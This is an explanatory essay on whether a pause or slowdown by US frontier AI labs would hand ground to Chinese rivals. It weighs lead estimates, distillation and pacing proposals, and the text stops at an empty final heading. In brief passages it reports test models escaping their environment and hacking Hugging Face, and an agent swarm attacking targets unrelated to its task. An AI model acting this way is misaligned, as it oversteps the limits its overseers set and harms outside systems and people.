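# Would a Pause by US AI Developers Shift the Work to Less Careful or Foreign Competitors?

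## The argument and the proposals it answers

A pause in AI development is a halt to training or developing AI models more capable than today's, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing is a milder measure that lets capabilities keep growing, but more slowly, for example through a legal cap on the computing power that companies may use for research. Researchers and campaigners have called for a pause since 2023. In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies began asking for pacing, because they think AI is improving faster than anyone is learning to control it.

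Many opponents of a pause accept that AI poses some danger but argue that a pause would shift the work to less careful companies or to other countries, above all China. The world would then, they say, get the same technology from less trustworthy developers. Opponents of restraint made similar arguments earlier about the hydrogen bomb, encryption software and stem cell research.

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time and the few labs that build them, which in the United States are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Building these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Anthropic, in a policy paper on the US and China in 2028, called compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model, and many proposals for slowing AI, or for slowing China, target it. Most American frontier models stay on computers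 that their makers control, and customers pay for access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, as 80,000 Hours explained in *China's AI runs on American chips*. If an American developer paused, its customers could therefore switch to a Chinese model without dealing with a Chinese company, and nobody could recall the copies they had downloaded.

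### The premises

Put as premises, the objection runs:

1. The developer that pauses gives something up, such as a product, a line of research or some months of progress.
2. A rival can supply what is missing, or can carry on regardless.
3. The rival is less careful than the developer that paused.
4. The result is worse than if nobody had paused.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. A rival might win customers and be just as careful. If a careless rival gains a little while the pause allows a great deal of safety research, the pause was still worthwhile. An objector therefore has to show that a rival gained and also compare that gain with what the pause achieved.

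A rival can gain through displacement or through catch-up, though public debate often treats the two as the same. Displacement happens when work, customers, staff or money moves to a competitor because someone else held back. For example, a bank might sign with OpenAI because Anthropic withdrew the model it used. Catch-up requires no such movement. The rival does what it would have done anyway, and the gap closes because the leader has slowed. Displacement can be seen in contracts, hiring and market shares, but detecting catch-up requires comparing what the rivals' models can do.

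In the simplest model of catch-up, the leader and follower have been improving at the same speed, with the leader L months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction s of that speed and the follower does not slow, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months of progress every month and closes after L/(1 − s) months. The follower catches up in L months if the leader pauses completely (s = 0), and in 2L months if the leader works at half speed.

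This argument assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, disputes what it describes as a common intuition, that China would keep going at roughly the same rate until it took the lead. Chinese labs save effort by following closely behind American ones, which the article calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort in another rider's slipstream. One form of drafting is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If the follower also slows, to a fraction f of its earlier speed, the gap shrinks by only f − s a month, where s is the leader's reduced speed, and the gap grows if f falls below s. The article is also sceptical about displacement, because revenue that US labs lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

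How much either mechanism matters depends on who pauses. When one US lab pauses, its nearest rivals are other US labs with similar models and chips and the same pool of customers and engineers. Displacement can then happen quickly, and the claim that the rival is less careful compares two American companies. When a common rule makes all US labs pause, no customer can leave for a laxer American lab. Foreign competition remains, and because Chinese labs start from behind, catch-up becomes the main worry.

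"Less careful" also means different things in the two cases. It refers to testing, safeguards and security when people say it of an American competitor, but usually to what the technology would be used for when they say it of China. 80,000 Hours summarised the fear as one of an authoritarian government building history's most powerful technology, and that fear would remain even if Chinese developers tested their models more thoroughly than American developers did. An objector who claims that Chinese developers are less careful about safety has to show that separately.

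### From the 2023 letter to pacing

The first proposal to draw wide attention came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

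No major lab announced such a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5, but it continued to extend GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2 and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Google released Gemini in December. Because the labs did not pause, the episode offers no evidence about where the work would have gone if they had.

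The China objection was circulating within months. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse traces it to a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who saw the greatest risk of AI as China achieving global dominance in it and the West failing to. Andreessen offered a five-point plan in response, and Woodhouse reads three of the points as amounting to not regulating AI.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure "not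 to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. This request is narrow because it concerns the ability to slow down later and would not slow anyone now, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The companies' replies were warm but conditional. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's view that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman went a little further in a podcast interview that day, saying that society might need time to harden itself against the new capabilities. A week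 earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

That incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave on 12 September for going beyond the July statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei described a swarm of AI agents attacking targets unrelated to their task, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

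Amodei also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. He thought there was no good use for the extra time then, because the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling systems that could. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He argued that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

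His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
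- The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

Amodei accepts a large part of the objection and builds it into his plan. In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says that if democracies slow by more than the US lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In terms of the catch-up sum, the slowdown s is the policy choice and the lead L is its limit, so a larger L would allow more slowing. Amodei therefore asked Washington to keep China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against two ways around such a ban, smuggling and the remote use of chips in other countries, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*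 also lists protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. When the essay appeared, Anthropic had already made some small voluntary delays.

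In the same essay, Amodei argues against a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay, noted that only the first reason depends on rivals. Because that reason appears to concern a pause that leaves China out, he asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would not, his conclusion rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safe development, and would be the same without the China objection.

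### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and models policies for slowing it, answered the November essay the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group supported most of the proposed rules but rejected the strategy behind them. It argued that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. It concluded that a domestic slowdown that stays within the lead must end too early, and that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

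Lifland therefore argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) regardless, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it can without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China too.

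The group also modeled the effect of the waiting period, on the generous assumptions that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Even so, it estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are forecasts, and Lifland considers them highly uncertain. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but by these estimates the waiting period, his most concrete speed limit, would provide a few months of that. The group prefers caps on the compute that labs may devote to AI research.

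Amodei and Lifland both eventually want an agreement with Beijing, and their disagreement is partly about how to get one. Amodei would widen the US lead and negotiate from there, while Lifland would give up some of it at the outset as a signal. No government has yet tried either course in AI.

### The objection in Washington

President Donald Trump answered the September essay within a day. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in Ireland, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said there could be guardrails but named none, and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Later in the month he dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Mike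 Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge.

The slogan has a serious argument behind it. If AI becomes the most important source of economic and military power, whoever leads will set the terms on which everyone else uses it, including the safety rules. A country that gives up the lead for the sake of safety then loses its influence over safety too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that one way to win is to reach superintelligence first and another is to own the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of the Qwen family in six months. Rules that require evaluators inside the lab, tests before release and an owner able to withdraw the model are hard to reconcile with a product that anyone can copy. Such rules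 could stop American companies from competing for those users. Developing countries would then build on Chinese models, a real shift of users that might be hard to reverse.

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a post of 13 September, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is widening, so they need nobody's permission. He objected to their asking the government for relief from antitrust law so that they could coordinate, and for an approval regime that would also cover companies nowhere near the frontier. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

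If Sacks is right about the duopoly, a slowdown by two companies would do the country little harm in the short run, because nobody is close behind them. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, quoted by 80,000 Hours, that China is close enough for every month to count. His other main complaint is about who benefits from regulation. When the November essay appeared, he called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments and the makers of small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. On this argument, too, work would shift, but towards the companies asking for the rules. Vice President JD Vance had a similar suspicion and said that the labs' appeal for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to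 regulate them' says JD Vance*.

Others dispute the race framing itself. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. No one had a clear answer, though the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet the belief that China is about to win persists, with people citing its electricity supply, engineers or factories. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to slow down. This is a fair criticism of Amodei as well as of Trump, since a plan to extend the lead and then use it to slow down needs to specify when the slowdown would start.

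Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the last premise. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that doing so would lead to catastrophe. He argues that nobody has shown how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control it.

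### The reaction in Beijing

Chinese officials and state media read Amodei's September essay as a plan against China. An editorial in the Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU.* (2026) reported that the Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported.

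The charge has some basis. Amodei wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Global Times highlighted this passage in an article that Sputnik reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for both China's cooperation and restrictions on China. A state can bargain with a rival while holding it back, but the restrictions give Beijing an obvious reason to distrust the offer. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who see no real difference between Amodei and his opponents in Washington because, in their view, both want to contain China.

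These are public statements by a party newspaper and a ministry about a proposal paired with chip controls, so they are poor evidence of how China would respond to an offer of equal restraint. The Global Times also acknowledged the danger, arguing that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. That month, the two governments also took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

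### What pause advocates ask for

People who campaign for a pause complain that the objection targets a proposal they do not make. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps describing a bilateral agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone. Under this agreement, both countries would slow the training of new models and keep running existing ones as planned. The supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and quotes the best-known advocates. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most famous proponent, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that none of them suffers for agreeing.

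David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the US and China do, and an international pause follows. A lab or country that promises to stop if its rivals stop gives up nothing until they do, so rivals have no interval in which to take over its work or close the gap. An objector to this proposal has to argue that China would refuse, or would sign and cheat. Both worries are reasonable, and the second depends on whether each side could check the other's data centres.

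Some proposals don't wait for an agreement. Lifland's plan begins with an American pause before one exists, and ChinaTalk's article argues that the US could regulate on its own without necessarily needing one. Both have to account for how quickly Chinese labs could catch up. Lifland would limit the risk by resuming development if talks fail, but every month of American restraint during the negotiations would still use up some of the lead unless Chinese labs slowed down as well.

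## If all US labs slowed: what would happen to Chinese AI

No government has made every US lab slow down at once, so nobody has seen how Chinese labs would respond. Researchers have measured the current US lead and estimated how much Chinese labs gain by following American ones. Together, these figures give a rough idea of how long US labs could slow down before Chinese labs caught up.

### How large the lead is

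Evaluators normally measure the American lead in months by testing the best Chinese model and finding how long ago an American model first did equally well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap is more useful to policymakers, but estimating it requires forecasting chips, talent and research speed, so most published figures are backward-looking. Those figures can also change suddenly, because a lab may release nothing for months and then close much of the gap in a day. The gap also varies by field, since a Chinese model can match an American one in coding while trailing it in other areas.

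Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap in points has also varied widely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP, puts the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points by November 2025.

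Two government institutes tested the same Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and disagreed about whether China was catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months, so by its measure the gap was narrowing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

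The choice of tests probably explains some of this. CAISI found that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and notes that the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, showed a roughly constant gap.

Press coverage of China's AI progress has swung more widely than measurements of it. After the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article itself described K3 more modestly, as near the frontier and 40% cheaper. Chris McGuire writes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint US-UK government assessment judged K3 to be closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

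In the latest Artificial Analysis scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, comparing slightly older models. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

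All these figures use public release dates, which may understate the US lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese labs rush to release theirs. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, based on its author's personal estimate. That makes the lead about seven months for publicly available models and about nine when unreleased models are included.

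Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, objects to putting any single number on the US lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he points out that Chinese models, because they are open, let some users do things they cannot do with American ones. This is a good reason to expect Chinese models to win some customers, but it has less bearing on who first builds a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

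### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

Given how little compute Chinese labs have, it is surprising that they are only seven months behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to explain this with an estimate that ChinaTalk reported in December 2026. It has three steps:

1. The top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.
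2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for China.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measures.

A lab with less compute can reach the same capability later, so a compute gap can be expressed in months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. Labs also add chips. Together, these trends let a lab with a sixteenth of the compute eventually make up the difference. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months on IFP's figures. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation are therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares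 distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Other writers use different figures for the size of the American advantage and for the time it is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American advantage at about nine times, which is worth about 10 months on IFP's conversion. The 13-month figure is a reasonable middle estimate with a wide margin on either side.

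Distillation lets a follower train on a stronger model's finished answers and skip much of the expensive trial and error that produced them. American labs now spend more than half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training rewards its successes. In early 2024 the share was a twentieth, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

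The overall compute saving from distillation is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Distillation reduced the training compute needed by more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems, but only several-fold on graduate-level science questions. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though this was partly due to other methods. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills but does not make up for a tenfold shortage. That is consistent with IFP's fourfold figure, but both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

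Epoch AI also describes limits to copying. Smaller copies lose more of the original model's ability. R1 answered 71.5% of the science questions correctly, while a 32-billion-parameter copy answered 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter copy answered 33.8%. Copies may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which would be another reason to think that public scores understate the American lead. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

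Chinese labs appear to distil on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In February, it had attributed about 13 million of 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, which sought coding skills. These are accusations by a competitor that wants the practice outlawed, and SCSP treats them as unverified. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot has denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI).

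Drafting includes more than distillation. A Chinese lab a few months behind can also save effort in these ways:

- It can copy methods that a US lab has shown to work. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months, some of them with several times less training compute.
- It can buy the same training material later and more cheaply. US labs pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments used in reinforcement learning, and the sellers then offer them more widely at lower prices.
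- It can use American models as assistants in its own research.
- It can learn from blog posts, gossip and returning employees, or steal secrets and even the models themselves.

ChinaTalk concludes that without any of this, Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind. Epoch AI is more sceptical about the value of copied ideas. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and American labs copy Chinese ideas too. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying ideas were enough.

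Chinese labs also depend on American chips. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If Chinese labs lost both, the 3.25-month conversion implies they would fall almost three months further behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect attempts to extract it. Early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested from Anthropic's models by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and ChinaTalk thinks the safeguards protect coding less well than mathematics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects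 the effect to show first in the updates that Chinese labs release between flagship models, because those updates depend more on distilled data. Any effect on the measured lead should therefore become visible during 2027.

### A worked illustration

If both sides slow, the catch-up calculation gives L/(f − s) months to parity, where L is the American lead in months and s and f are the reduced American and Chinese speeds. The table illustrates this for a lead of seven months. The speeds in it are round numbers, not estimates.

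| Chinese speed | Parity if US labs work at half speed | Parity if US labs stop |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | about 9 months |
| Half | never | 14 months |

If US labs run at half speed, a modest slowdown at Chinese labs doubles the time they need to catch up. If Chinese labs also slow to half speed, the US lead stays at seven months for as long as the slowdown lasts. But if US labs stop completely, Chinese labs eventually catch up at any speed above zero, and their dependence on American progress only delays this.

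The same calculation shows how much extra time for safety work a slowdown could provide. At half speed, US labs would do seven months' worth of development in the 14 months before Chinese labs caught up, so they would gain seven extra months. A full stop would also gain them seven. If Chinese labs keep full speed, the extra time always equals the lead, however much the US slows. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than either the seven-month or the nine-month lead. If Chinese labs fell to three-quarters speed, US labs at half speed would gain 14 months before parity, which would cover his lower figure.

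The speed of Chinese progress would not stay constant. After a full stop, Chinese labs could still learn from the American models already on sale, so they might hardly slow at first. The benefit would shrink as they drew closer, and at parity they would have nothing left to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons was that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to truly surpass the leader. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Unlike a water-skier, though, Chinese labs could keep moving after the leader stopped, because they have their own engineers and chips.

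IFP's figures suggest that Chinese labs working at full speed would reach parity in 26 months if US labs ran at half speed, and in 13 months if US labs stopped. This assumes that copying gives Chinese labs no lasting help in surpassing the model they copied, so they must close the full 13-month gap with their own resources. If the copied skills do help them go further, parity would come sooner.

Successful measures against distillation would let the US lead grow towards 13 months, but they would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so a later US slowdown would do less to slow China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in such measures, argues that blocking distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

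Once Chinese labs caught up, they would have to run the kind of failed experiments that US labs run now, with far less compute than US labs have. US labs that had only slowed down could then make faster progress by following the Chinese labs' work, which would be easy because most leading Chinese companies publish their models. US labs that had stopped completely could not respond until the stop ended.

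### Compute limits, waiting periods and delayed releases

The effect on China also depends on how US labs slow down. ChinaTalk compares two policies. One restricts what the labs may use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. The other lets them keep building but makes them test new models for longer before releasing them to the public. ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing, because capabilities inside the labs would grow as fast as before.

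Limiting US labs' compute would shrink their lead less than proportionally, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. US labs that gave up half their compute would still have eight times as much as their Chinese rivals. On IFP's conversion, the lead based on compute alone would drop from 13 months to just under 10. Giving up three-quarters would reduce it to 6.5 months before accounting for distillation, and Chinese labs could then roughly catch up if they kept distilling as well as they do now. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

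That conclusion assumes US compute keeps growing from its lower level. If the law set a fixed cap instead, Chinese compute would keep rising towards it and the US lead would keep shrinking.

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, reaches a similar view with a different argument. He considers a cap on the compute that labs spend on research while they continue to deploy AI, and assumes it would improve safety. He argues that the US could accept this cap because its main advantage is in compute, where it leads by several years, while its research lead is only a few months. US companies would keep their chips and could return them to research if China came too close, provided the government could detect China's progress in time.

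A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have a smaller effect. Lifland estimated that it would cause delays of 2 to 5 months. If Chinese labs didn't slow, those delays would shrink a seven-month US lead to about five months by the time AI research was fully automated, and to between two and three and a half months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period alone would therefore be unlikely to put China ahead.

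Amodei's version would not necessarily stop a company from selling the new model, so Chinese labs could distil the model or use it in their own research while its developer waited. Regulators could avoid this by delaying the release as well.

Delaying the release of US models would mainly affect Chinese labs, which learn from them. In ChinaTalk's example, distillation and similar techniques are worth about six months of progress to China. If US labs hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries' best models may hardly change, or might even shift in America's favour. Epoch AI also lists selective release among the things that could stop labs with little compute from keeping up. But delayed release does little for people who fear what happens inside the labs, since an unreleased model can still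 escape, help build its successor or be stolen.

### Where the estimates could be wrong

Chinese labs might depend on American progress much less than IFP thinks. SCSP notes that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek has invented widely admired methods for making models more efficient. Webster told the New York Times that distillation is not the only reason Chinese models are excellent and that "there is real innovation going on." If distillation turned out to put Chinese labs ahead by two months rather than six and a half, a US slowdown would barely affect them, and it would make sense to plan for the full-speed row of the table.

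Epoch AI doubts that Chinese labs could pass the frontier through inventiveness alone. Testing a new method takes compute, some methods save more compute at larger scale, and many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most chips. Chinese research has also often followed American products. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. ByteDance's ban on distillation should provide better evidence of how much Chinese labs gain from distilling. If its models keep pace with those of other Chinese labs over the next year, distillation matters less than IFP estimates, although ByteDance has more chips than most of those labs, which could also help it keep pace.

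A greater danger of slowing US labs is that Chinese labs could speed up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say that their models already accelerate their own research. A waiting period or a compute cap would limit this effect in the United States but not in China. If Chinese labs worked at one and a half times their former speed and US labs at half theirs, a seven-month US lead would last only seven months. Chinese labs have less compute to run AI researchers, so they would probably gain less than unrestricted US labs would, but under this policy the US labs would be restricted.

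China could also pool its chips in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies. When it was written, the group estimated that the US had about five times as much compute as China, but even Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips while America's stayed divided, it could catch up or even take the lead. An American pause might persuade Beijing to try.

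The length of the slowdown matters too. Epoch AI thinks export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production will probably keep the gap from narrowing much within two or three years, but it is far less sure about the longer run. Its forecast therefore covers a slowdown of a year or two, but not the many years that Lifland wants.

These doubts make a precise date for parity worthless, but they aren't a reason to think China would carry on at its old speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is what the gap would become if the US slowed down. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal to Chinese capabilities and because US labs can do something about it.

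### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Even if the estimates are right that the US could slow down for a year without losing its lead, Qian doubts this would settle the debate in Washington, because people there also worry about Chinese strengths that benchmarks don't measure. She examines whether each of several such strengths could change the frontier during a slowdown.

- Talent: well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and offer less compute for experiments.
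- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps to run less efficient chips and cannot replace the advanced ones that China lacks.
- Data: Chinese and American labs draw largely on the same internet text, of which about 1.1% is in Chinese. The later stages of training, which need specialised data, accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and should reach about 55% by late 2026. China's industry for producing such data is still young.

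These answers are persuasive for a slowdown of a year or two but weaker for one lasting a decade, because China could use that time to train more researchers and learn to make better chips.

Qian thinks the fear of losing to China is mainly psychological, and the past two years partly support this view. The measured lead fell to almost zero points when R1 came out, recovered, and seemed to vanish again in headlines about Kimi K3. Opponents of regulation argued throughout that America could not risk slowing down. They are not necessarily wrong, since someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power could reasonably want a lead much longer than seven months, but a better estimate of the lead would not change that person's mind.

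Delaying releases could worsen the fear that China is catching up, even while it protected the real American lead. If American labs are nine months ahead and already hold each model for two months before release, the public sees a gap of seven months. Holding each model for six months longer would shrink that public gap to about one month, at least until the lack of new American models to copy slowed Chinese labs. Newspapers would report that China had caught up, and the government would have to defend the policy with evidence about models that nobody outside the labs could use.

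## When one lab holds back and its rivals do not

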